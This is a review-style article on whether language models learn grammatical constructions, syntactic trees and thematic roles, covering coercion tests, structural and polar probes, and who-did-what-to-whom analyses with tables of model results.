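| Construction | Example | What the pattern contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Barbara sliced the bread | someone acts on something |
| Ditransitive | Jennifer sliced Terry an apple | someone transfers something to someone |
| Caused motion | Meg sliced the ham onto the plate | someone makes something move |
| Resultative | Nancy sliced the tire open | someone makes something change state |

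*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) adopts a principle that co-author Laura Michaelis proposed in 2004, that a word's meaning adapts to its grammatical context when the two clash. In this adaptation, called coercion, syntax overrides a lexical cue, but the case is milder than "the bone chewed the dog" because the resulting event makes sense.

The famous example is a poor test of a model because anyone who sees "sneezed", "napkin", "off" and "table" in any order can guess roughly what happened. The sentence also appears in published explanations of coercion. The prompt in *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena* (2024) includes a version of it, with a note that the sneezing makes the napkin move, and a counterexample in which a cane helps someone into a car. Both sentences have a verb, an object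 and a destination, but the cane only assists the movement and doesn't cause it. A model therefore can't identify caused motion from the order of the parts alone.

### Sorting by verb or by construction

In an experiment from 2000, 17 people sorted 16 sentences into four piles by overall meaning. The sentences combined four verbs with four constructions, so participants could sort by verb, putting all the "slice" sentences together, or by construction, putting all the ditransitives together. On average, their piles were closer to a sort by construction than to a sort by verb. In a later study of Chinese speakers learning English, beginners sorted by verb and advanced learners by construction.

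In *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) gave a version of this task to RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion tokens, and to smaller models trained on between 1 million and 1 billion. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens, grouped these averages into four clusters and counted how many sentences would have to change clusters for the grouping to be purely by verb or purely by construction. Only the model trained on 1 million tokens grouped the sentences more by verb. The tendency to group by construction grew with the amount of training text.

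The researchers avoided repeating words among sentences that shared a construction. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) concludes that the models must therefore have recognised a common pattern. This does not follow, because sentences can contain the same kinds of word without sharing any individual words. A ditransitive sentence often names two people, a caused-motion sentence usually names a place, and a resultative may contain an adjective such as "open". An average of token vectors could reflect those differences even if the words were in random order. Shuffling the words first would have been a useful control.

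Li and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to removing lexical cues. They filled templates with random real words to produce sentences such as "She traded her the epicenter". They then compared RoBERTa's hidden state for the verb with its average hidden states for four common verbs, each close in meaning to one construction: "gave" for the ditransitive, "put" for caused motion, "made" for the resultative and "took" for removal (as in "he declined it from her"). In every construction, the random verbs were on average closest to the matching common verb. When the comparison used rarer verbs such as "handed" and "placed", the matching verb was always closest or second closest.

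The model might have identified two of the constructions from the words "on" and "from", but the ditransitive and resultative templates had no such clue. A more serious problem, which Li and colleagues also point out, is that about 87 percent of uses of "give" are ditransitive, so the vector for "gave" may record the pattern of words that usually surrounds it. The vector for "traded" could then resemble it because both verbs have two objects, without representing any idea of transfer. The experiment shows that the construction affects how the model represents a verb, but not that the model understands what the construction means. To test that, the researchers suggest asking whether the sentence implies that one person received something.

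In *Lessons from LLMs for Human Language*, Goldberg (2026) argues that models learn constructions together with their meanings. Part of the evidence comes from Pythia, a base model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its hidden states separated ditransitives from sentences with "to" most clearly where people strongly preferred one version. A simple rule about word order would not predict this graded sensitivity. However, people's preferences depend on features such as pronouns and the length of the objects, so the separation may partly reflect those features.

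### Drawing conclusions from a construction

*The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models recognise the construction in its title and, separately, whether they understand it. This construction means that one quality increases with another, although none of its words means "if" or "increases". The researchers first checked whether BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa could distinguish the construction from lookalikes made of the same words, for example "the harder the two cats fight" from "the harder two fight the cats". A simple classifier could separate the two kinds using the models' hidden states.

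One test of meaning used prompts containing two general statements, such as "The stronger you are, the faster you are" and "The weaker you are, the slower you are." The prompt added that Terry is stronger than John, and the model had to choose whether Terry is faster or slower than John. The largest DeBERTa chose correctly 47 percent of the time. The larger version of BERT scored 37 percent when the wrong adjective came later in the prompt and 67 percent when the right one came later.

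The models were also biased toward particular adjectives. When the researchers changed the statements so that stronger people were slower, which changed the correct answer, the smallest DeBERTa still chose the same adjective in more than 99 percent of cases. The construction had almost no effect on its choice.

Weissweiler and colleagues tried to correct for such preferences by dividing each adjective's probability by its probability in prompts that gave no relevant information. They still concluded that no model did clearly better than chance. But with one form of the correction, the larger version of RoBERTa scored between 69 and 78 percent on three variants of the test, which suggests that it did. The task also requires the model to apply a general statement to a particular person, so a model could fail even if it understood the construction.

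These models date from 2018 to 2020, and newer ones do better on at least some constructions. The title of *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) states the opposite conclusion for paired-focus constructions, such as "let alone" in "she doesn't eat fish, let alone meat". But Bonial and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Scivetti and others in which models drew the right inferences from common constructions and did much worse on rarer ones with the same syntax. That is what one would expect if the models had learned each construction's meaning from examples.

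*CxMP* (2026) tests whether models can link constructions to thematic roles. Its questions about resultative sentences ask which participant changed and which caused the change. For constructions with two participants, a second version swaps their positions, so a model can't succeed by knowing which one usually acts. Small models did poorly, and open models with 70 billion parameters still had trouble with some constructions.

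### Extending a pattern and holding back

Bonial and colleagues tested coercion with nouns that name containers. In "Mary drained the bottle", the bottle stands for its contents. Using the contents to stand for the container, as in "Mary broke the wine", sounds much stranger. To rule out memory of familiar phrases, the researchers invented nouns and introduced each one in four sentences. In one passage, someone rinses a glempkit, corks it and lifts it by the rim, and then "he sipped the glempkit". In the competing passage, someone blends and dissolves a tropmir, and then "he chipped the tropmir". The researchers had the instruction-tuned models choose the more natural option, except for Qwen3-32B, which they scored by surprisal, like the base model. Two people judged the 60 pairs with invented nouns.

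| Model | Container for contents, real nouns (%) | Container for contents, invented nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 66 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 80 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 49 |
| People | not tested | 94 |

With 60 pairs, a model that guesses will often score anywhere between about 37 and 63 percent, so three of these models show no clear ability with invented nouns. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B do show it, though they score below people. The test also differs from the napkin example because the verb "sip" calls for a liquid, so the conflict is between a verb and a noun. A model could resolve it by knowing what people sip, with little help from syntax. Preferring the sentence about the glempkit also doesn't prove that the model took the word to mean the glempkit's contents.

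Speakers also have to know when not to extend a pattern. English allows "the sleeping cat" and "the cat that was asleep", but "the asleep cat" sounds wrong. The restriction applies to certain adjectives that begin with "a-", such as "afraid" and "ashamed", and comes from their history as prepositional phrases. One explanation is that speakers learn it through statistical preemption, in which they keep hearing alternatives such as "the cat that was asleep" where "the asleep cat" would have fitted, and conclude that "the asleep cat" is not available.

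People extend the restriction to adjectives they have never encountered. Bonial and colleagues used invented pairs such as "asneld" and "blelming" to compare their models with the participants in a 2011 study. The table shows the percentage of uses in which each adjective appeared before the noun.

| | Real, like "asleep" | Real, like "sleeping" | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, like "blelming" |
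|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.5 | 85 | 42.5 | 50 |

The models avoided "the asleep cat" but not "the asneld cat". A model can get the real adjectives right by remembering where each one occurs, but the invented ones require it to generalise about the class. GPT-5.4's apparent preference for the wrong form amounts to only four of the 40 items. But none of the models had a gap like the one in the human data, and two others that the researchers scored by surprisal had gaps of 45 and 55 points in the opposite direction. People produced sentences while the models chose between two, so the gap sizes are not strictly comparable.

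When the researchers asked directly, the models almost always assigned invented adjectives to the right class. They could identify the class without applying its restriction, much as a model can encode syntactic structure without using it. Bonial and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction gives no direct signal about combinations that never occur, whereas the clues needed for coercion are present in the sentence.

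The models did slightly better with a restriction that follows from meaning. "Sarah sold her sister the document" is fine, but verbs for moving something along, such as "pull" and "carry", sound less natural in this two-object pattern than with "to her sister". After reading four sentences in which an invented verb meant something like selling, GPT-5.4 chose the two-object pattern for 32.5 percent of items, compared with 20 percent when the verb meant something like transporting. The difference was larger for GPT-4o-mini (35 versus 12.5 percent) and small or absent for the other models. There were 40 items of each kind, so GPT-5.4's difference amounts to five items.

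## Reading syntactic trees from a model's internal states

The tests described so far judge a model by its output. *Schrödinger's tree* contrasts these behavioural tests with probing, which examines the model's hidden states. A probe can look for a syntactic tree even for a sentence like "the dog chewed the bone", where a correct answer isn't evidence that the model used syntax.

### Turning a tree into distances

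A dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "the dog chewed the bone", "dog" and "bone" both depend on "chewed", and each "the" depends on its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Dog" and "bone" are 2 steps apart, and the two copies of "the" are 4 steps apart. As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out, a full set of these distances fits only one tree, because any two words at distance 1 are linked.

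In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether hidden states contain these distances. A hidden state has to hold much more than syntax, so they looked for a linear map B that keeps the syntactic information and discards the rest. In the invented example below, each hidden state has five numbers, and B deletes the last one.

| Word | Hidden state h | After the map, Bh |
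|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0, 4) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| chewed | (0, 0, 0, 0, 9) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| bone | (0, 0, 1, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The probe's distance between words i and j is ||B(h_i − h_j)||², found by subtracting one mapped vector from the other, squaring each number and adding up the squares. This gives 1 for "dog" and "chewed", 1 + 1 = 2 for "dog" and "bone", and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the two copies of "the". All ten distances match the tree. Without the map, "dog" would be much closer to "bone" (2) than to "chewed" (26), because the fifth number separates nouns from verbs. The squared distance equals the number of links between two words because each link here is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of such steps add up.

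A real B mixes all the numbers in a hidden state. To find it, Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with trees drawn by linguists. Training adjusts B, but never the language model, to make this total as small as possible:

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) × Σ over word pairs of | steps(i, j) − ||B(h_i − h_j)||² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence, and dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating.

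On new sentences the distances are only approximate, so the experimenter computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and link each pair unless a path already connects it. Suppose the probe gives these distances:

- the–dog 0.8
- the–bone 0.9
- dog–chewed 1.1
- chewed–bone 1.4
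- chewed–the (the second one) 1.7

If all other pairs are farther apart, the first four links connect every word and the tree is correct. If the last distance were 1.3, the procedure would link "chewed" to "the" and then skip the link between "chewed" and "bone", so only three of the four links would be correct.

The usual score is the percentage of correct links. Hewitt and Manning compared BERT and ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018, with several baselines.

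| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8 |
| Every word linked to the next one | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 |

The untrained network has learned no syntax, so its score of 59.8 is a better baseline for BERT than zero. The map needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024. The protocol is still in use, for example in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026).

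*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, shows why such distances could help a model predict text. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but in its syntactic tree "was" is 1 step from "chef" and 4 from "store". A model with access to these distances could predict a continuation in which the chef, not the store, needs food.

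### Adding the type of relation

Swapping the nouns in "the dog chewed the bone" gives "the bone chewed the dog", which has the same tree distances. Both nouns are 1 step from the verb in both sentences, so even a perfect structural probe could not identify the subject. Hewitt and Manning trained another map to recover each word's depth, its number of steps from the top of the tree. Depth shows which of two linked words is the head, but the subject and object have the same depth in both sentences.

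*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a "Polar Probe", which also uses the direction from one word's vector to another's. Training pushes relations of the same type, such as subject, to point the same way, and relations of different types to point at right angles to each other. In the example above, the step from "chewed" to "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the step to "bone" is (0, 0, 1, 0). If the first direction marks subjects in every sentence, the probe can identify "bone" as the subject of "the bone chewed the dog".

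This goal conflicts slightly with matching distances. The step from each noun to its "the" now has to point the same way, so the two copies of "the" are at a squared distance of 2 instead of 4. True links still have a distance of 1 and all other pairs at least 2, so the spanning tree does not change. The Polar Probe also found about as many links as the structural probe in the experiments.

The researchers measured how well direction reveals type by calculating how often two relations of the same type were more closely aligned than two of different types. The Polar Probe scored 95 percent, the structural probe 74 percent, and the untransformed hidden states 80 percent. The hidden states probably scored that high because nouns cluster together and so do verbs, so word class alone partly indicates the relation type. With an untrained language model, the Polar Probe scored 50 percent, which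 is chance.

A stricter score counts a link only if its direction and type are also correct. BERT-large scored 70.2 percent, Llama 2 7B 62.9 and Mistral 7B 60.6. BERT may have an advantage because its heads, unlike those of Llama and Mistral, also use the text after a word. The link types are grammatical relations, so finding agents and patients requires other probes.

### Probing nonsense sentences

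A probe learns from thousands of parsed sentences and can use anything in the hidden states that helps it predict the parses. If "chewed" and "bone" often occur together, or if most words depend on a neighbour, the probe may learn those patterns instead of recovering a tree that the model has built.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested the role of word meaning. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary English, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They then replaced many of the test sentences' nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings, which left the sentences' syntactic trees unchanged.

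The "perceptron probe" uses the same distance formula but is trained to produce a correct spanning tree instead of correct distances. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on nonsense sentences, but all three models still beat the baselines. BERT was 20.4 points ahead of a probe that had only a fixed vector for each word and its position.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, where 1 is perfect. One baseline ignored the words and predicted the most typical tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from simply linking each word to the next.

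These baselines do well partly because the task leaves out the directions and labels of relations. Without them, five words can form only 125 different trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and 36 types of relation raises the number to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) therefore uses a probe that recovers both directions and labels for its own tests on nonsense sentences in five languages.

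The drop shows that the probes relied partly on familiar words, but the models may still have encoded the syntax. A probe trained on the hidden states of ordinary words may work poorly on those of invented words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore draw no conclusion about the models, and they recommend training probes on nonsense sentences as well.

The way they handled tokens may also have lowered the scores. A tokenizer usually splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, and they used only the first piece's hidden state. The ending that marks a plural or a verb form tends to be in a later piece. GPT-2's hidden state for the first piece cannot contain information about later pieces, which may be why GPT-2 did worst. Word meaning can't easily explain BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points, though the sentences kept their function words and endings.

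### Distance and the variety of head words

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for other factors that interfere with probes. They applied the structural and Polar probes to Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, using web text and 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

The distance between linked words in the sentence had the largest effect on the probes' accuracy. In sentences such as "the mouse quickly and silently moves", the three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. However, in "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did best on the deepest pair, "fox" and "protects", because the two words are adjacent.

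A single prepositional phrase often caused the Polar Probe to produce the wrong tree. For "the mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link the verb to both nouns, so incorrect trees outnumbered correct ones. It made more errors when the nouns had the same number than when they differed, as in "the mouse by the cats moves", because a noun that matches the verb is a plausible subject. Agreement tests usually show the opposite, since a noun that differs in number from the subject can lead a model to choose the wrong verb form.

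The predictability of the words made almost no difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes should therefore work better on nonsensical sentences than on long links. This seems to conflict with the results for invented words, but the experiment varied only predictability, and familiarity is a different lexical cue. An unexpected real word still has a vector that the model learned from its other uses, while an invented word does not.

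The probes still found far more links than the untransformed hidden states or a rule that links neighbouring words. Most links in the probes' training text join adjacent words, so the bias towards short links could come from how B was fitted. The models may also encode distant links less clearly.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) calculated probe accuracy separately for 42 types of relation. Probes did very well on set phrases such as "up to" and on passive auxiliaries such as "was". They did badly on the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", although links of this type are about as common as passive auxiliaries.

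Three properties of a relation explained 74 percent of the variation in accuracy for BERT-base, and between 61 and 75 percent across five models including GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For BERT-base, the fitted equation is

accuracy ≈ 1.045 − 0.252m + 0.163s − 0.082H,

where m is the average logarithm of the distance between the two words, s is the spread of those logarithms, and H is the diversity of the relation's head words in bits. Doubling every distance lowers the predicted accuracy by 0.252 × ln 2 ≈ 0.17, or 17 percentage points. Each additional bit of diversity lowers it by about 8 points.

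The diversity measure treats similar words as partly the same. Suppose a relation has only two head words, each used half the time. If the similarity of their vectors is 0, the diversity is −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit. If the similarity is 0.8, as it might be for "chewed" and "gnawed", the diversity is only −log₂(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.15 bits. The diversity of the dependent words had no comparable effect.

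Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on how abstract the representations are, since a fully abstract representation of "subject" would be the same for every verb. This effect is the best evidence in these studies that syntax in hidden states is entangled with particular words. But relations with diverse heads may be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguity. A "because" clause can often attach to several verbs in a long sentence, while a passive "was" rarely has more than one possible head. The probe also has to use the same B for every head word, so some of the entanglement could come from the probe.

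The researchers also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words shuffled, and recovered only 9.3 percent of links, compared with 81.5 percent for BERT-base. A random tree over 20 words would get about 10 percent right. The comparison is weak evidence about how much word meaning contributes to ordinary probe scores, because Hewitt and Manning recovered 26.8 percent from word vectors with no context at all. The shuffled model's score is lower than its words alone should allow, so something else may have gone wrong.

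### Probe scores and behaviour

If models rely on the trees that probes find, models with clearer trees should do better on grammaticality tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 and RoBERTa to Llama 3.1 8B. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's initial vector from its hidden states, then trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model. They compared the probes' accuracy on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP with the percentage of its minimal pairs that the model passed.

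The structural probe's scores explained about 5 percent of the variation in BLiMP scores, which was not statistically significant. A probe that also recovered the direction of links explained none of it. Of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, only the agreement of words such as "himself" and "themselves" showed a significant relationship. This relationship may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning also significantly predicted scores on irregular word forms.

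Overall scores might hide a relationship, since most links in a sentence don't affect the contrast under test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at single links that should matter. In "the prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model that prefers "aggravate" to "aggravates" ought to connect the verb with "prints". On three of four difficult sets of pairs, the probe found the link but the model failed on the pair, or the reverse, in 40 to 60 percent of cases for most models, compared with 50 percent for two unrelated coin tosses.

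A probe score is a poor measure of how much grammar a model has learned. In experiments by Vigneaux and colleagues, for example, BERT-base scored 81.5 percent, while the far larger GPT-J scored 78.3 percent. A researcher also cannot explain a model's choice of the correct verb by pointing to a tree that a probe extracted from the same sentence.

The evidence that there is no relationship at all is weaker. The overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models only a correlation above roughly 0.35 would be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest one. The comparison of single links does not depend on the number of models, but it used sentences in which another noun comes between subject and verb, or a question word is far from its verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes fail on sentences with a noun between subject and verb, even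 when there is only one intervening phrase. A model could encode the subject in a form that a linear distance doesn't capture, and still use it to choose the verb.

The results also do not contradict the finding that a simple map recovers most links in ordinary sentences, far more than the baselines do. The behavioural evidence for syntax never depended on probes. However, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a model produces its grammatical behaviour by using the tree that the probe found. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any hidden states, so their correlations cannot show which information the models used.

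## Whether sentence representations record who did what to whom

Since the subject of a sentence is not always the agent, researchers have also looked directly for thematic roles in hidden states, often by comparing the vectors of whole sentences.

### Measuring the similarity of two sentences

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Calculating it means multiplying the vectors number by number, adding up the products and dividing the total by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

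In the invented example below, the first two numbers stand for the words "lawyer" and "author". The third is 2 in an active sentence and −2 in a passive one. The fourth is 1 if the lawyer saves the author and −1 if the author saves the lawyer.

| Sentence | Vector | Similarity to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | (3, 3, 2, 1) | 1 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | (3, 3, −2, 1) | 15/23 ≈ 0.65 |
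| The author saved the lawyer | (3, 3, 2, −1) | 21/23 ≈ 0.91 |

The passive sentence changes the first sentence's syntax but keeps its meaning, and the role-swapped sentence does the reverse, so comparing the two similarities indicates whether roles or syntax have more influence on the vector. Syntax has more influence here, even though the fourth number records the agent perfectly. If that number were 3 or −3 instead, roles would have more influence, with similarities of 0.74 for the passive sentence and 0.42 for the role-swapped one.

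### Passives and swapped roles

Denning and colleagues, who had published an earlier version of the work in 2024, made this comparison with 94 reversible sentences adapted from a brain-imaging experiment. They tested four base models: BERT, GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Persimmon, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2023. They represented each sentence by the hidden state of its final period or, in BERT, of a marker at the start of the input. Some of the numbers in a hidden state are large for every sentence and would dominate the cosine, so they first rescaled each number by its average and spread.

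They also collected similarity ratings from 117 people. Each person rated one pair of each type, mixed in with unrelated pairs to hide the purpose of the experiment. The table ranks four sentences by their similarity to "the lawyer saved the author".

| Sentence | Roles | Rank in all four models | Rank for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | 1 | tied for 3 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | 2 | tied for 1 |
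| The attorney rescued the writer | same | 3 | tied for 1 |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | 4 | tied for 3 |

People ranked the sentences by who did what to whom and showed no reliable sensitivity to anything else. Across layers, the models' representation of the original sentence was closer to that of the role-swapped sentence than to that of the passive. This pattern was least consistent in Llama 2, where it still held in an estimated 77 to 91 percent of cases.

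Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences these vectors more than thematic roles do. However, shared words may explain part of the result, since the swapped sentence has the same words as the original and the passive adds "was" and "by". "The attorney rescued the writer" has the same syntax and roles as the original but different content words, and the models placed it further from the original than either the swapped sentence or the passive. *Sentence Smith* (2025), a method for generating test sentences for embedding models, deliberately uses this effect of shared words when it swaps roles to make distractors.

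### Twelve ways to describe one event

The roles might still be present in a small part of the hidden state. Denning and colleagues looked for them there by training classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same or opposite roles. The sentences from the first experiment were too simple for this, because a classifier could get the answer from word order and the word "by" alone. If two sentences name the participants in opposite orders and only one contains "by", they mean the same thing.

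The second experiment therefore used 12 structures, including "the man gave the woman the milk", "the milk was given to the woman by the man" and "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to". The structures differed in up to three features: active or passive voice, the order or marking of the objects, and whether the sentence began with a frame such as "it was the man who". Each structure appeared with 50 sets of words and with either participant as the giver, for a total of 1,200 sentences.

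The researchers first repeated the cosine comparison. When two sentences differed in one feature, pairs with the same roles had more similar representations than pairs with opposite roles in every model except BERT. When they differed in two or three features, the roles made no reliable difference in BERT, Llama 2 or Persimmon, and in GPT-2 the pairs with opposite roles had more similar representations. People rated pairs with the same roles as more similar regardless of how many features differed.

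The classifiers were linear, so each computed a weighted sum of its inputs and applied a cutoff. Each one received the difference between two sentences' hidden states. The researchers trained it on pairs from ten structures and tested it on the other two, for all 66 possible choices of two test structures. Accuracy was often above the chance level of 0.5 but mostly below 0.6. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged between 0.59 and 0.67, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on the test structures. Accuracy should not vary that much if the classifier had found a general code for roles.

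The task was harder than reading a role from one sentence. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives 0 if the roles match and either 2 or −2 if they don't. No single cutoff separates 0 from both 2 and −2. The classifier could still succeed if the pairs were ordered so that mismatches always gave 2. Low accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the hidden states lack the roles.

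### Roles in BERT's attention

Denning and colleagues also tested BERT's 144 attention heads. For each head, they took the ten attention weights that connected the relevant nouns and the verb in a sentence, and gave a linear classifier the weights from both sentences of a pair. Several heads did well, and the best, in layer 11, reached an accuracy of 0.79. Its score hardly changed with the number of syntactic differences between the sentences. As a rough comparison, about 70 percent of people rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with opposite roles.

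In this head, the verb and the direct object both gave more weight to the agent than to the patient. The patient also gave more weight to the agent than the agent gave to the patient. These patterns held in most of the structures, including many in which the agent came late in the sentence, so a simple preference for the first noun can't explain them.

The comparison with hidden states is somewhat uneven because the researchers had already located the participants and the verb for the attention classifier. The hidden-state classifier had to work from one token's vector, whose hundreds or thousands of numbers mostly encode other information. An attention head's weights also determine which information it adds to a token's vector, so if the verb attends heavily to the agent, the verb's hidden state should contain some trace of that, even if it is weak by the end of the sentence.

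Denning and colleagues acknowledge that linear classifiers could miss roles encoded in a more complicated way. They tested attention only in BERT because heads in the other models can't use later words, and the agent comes after the verb in many of the structures. The results cover word prediction in models from 2018 to 2023 and are weak evidence about current instruction-tuned or reasoning models. Testing whether BERT's predictions depend on this head would require an intervention.

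### Reading the role of a single noun

Another approach is to look at the hidden state of each noun. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to tell subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2, with one probe for each layer and one for the models' initial word vectors, which contain no information about context. Each probe was a small neural network trained on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary annotated text.

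They used the probe on the initial vectors to identify misleading nouns. If the probe classified "onion" as a likely object from the word alone, "onion" counted as typical in "the chef chopped the onion" and atypical in "the onion chopped the chef". The probes were accurate for typical nouns at every layer. For atypical nouns, the early-layer probes classified by the word's meaning, and accuracy rose gradually through the first half of the network. Averaging over all nouns would have hidden this rise because typical nouns are much more common.

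The researchers then swapped the subject and object in real sentences. The probes for later layers classified the same noun as an object in the original sentence and as a subject in the swapped one. BERT's hidden states therefore encode a noun's grammatical role even when its meaning suggests the opposite role, which is information that a list of the sentence's words does not contain.

The order of the nouns could have supplied this information, however. GPT-2 gave similar results, although its hidden state for a noun cannot reflect a later verb. To rule out rough position as an explanation, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. Accuracy on atypical nouns fell almost to chance. This control is weaker than it seems, because the scrambling could destroy the position cue it was supposed to preserve.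 Moves of two places can turn "the onion chopped the chef" into "the the chef onion chopped", which reverses the nouns.

Telling subjects from objects also does not establish that a model encodes who acted.

### Role information before and after training on the task

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested thematic roles with questions. Given "the dog took a long walk in the park", a model might be asked "Who took a walk?" and have to mark "the dog". They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia, then compared three ways of fitting them to the questions. The first trained the whole model on the task. The second froze the transformer's layers and trained a linear output step and the input word vectors. The third, a baseline, did the same with an untrained transformer.

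The first three score columns in the table give F1, which measures how well the words of the marked answer match those of the correct answer. The last column comes from a stricter test in which the word vectors also stayed fixed, except the vector for a separator between question and sentence.

| Parameters, without word vectors | Untrained layers | Frozen pretrained layers | Whole model trained | Gain from pretraining in the stricter test |
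|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 3.6 |

Pretraining seems to contribute 12 to 19 points in the main test, but no more than 3.6 in the stricter test, which keeps the word vectors fixed. Only the two largest models showed a statistically significant gain in that test. Much of the original difference therefore depended on adjusting the word vectors to the task. Keeping them fixed may also make the test too hard, because a small model then has only one trainable vector to help it distinguish the question from the sentence.

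The questions come from ordinary text, so a model can answer many of them from lexical cues. In the example, only the dog could take a walk. The study is evidence that pretraining helps a model answer questions about roles, but it doesn't separate syntax from plausibility as reversible sentences would.

### Neurons that respond to agents

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons whose activity varied with the role of the answer. These neurons were single units in the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. They switched off the neurons that seemed selective for agents, trained the model on the task and measured its score on questions about agents. The score fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model and 1.9 in the next, but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Each result came from only one training run.

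They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and Pythia, using five runs for each model and no further training after switching the neurons off.

| Model | Change in score on agent questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | −9.4 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 |

Switching off random neurons had almost no effect, so the large drops in the smallest models were specific to the chosen neurons. In both families, switching off the chosen neurons had a weaker effect in larger models. The effect did not clearly reverse, because the last figure is well within the variation between runs and the rise of 14.4 points is a single observation.

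Griffiths and Musolesi interpret the trend as a shift toward more distributed representations. In their other measurement, they switched off whole attention and token-processing steps one at a time and counted how many accounted for 80 percent of the total effect on agent questions. The result is ambiguous because the count rose from 2.3 of 4 in their smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in the larger GPT-2, but fell from 58 to 44 percent as a share of all steps. These models are too small to indicate how current systems organise roles.

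### Shared words across layers and models

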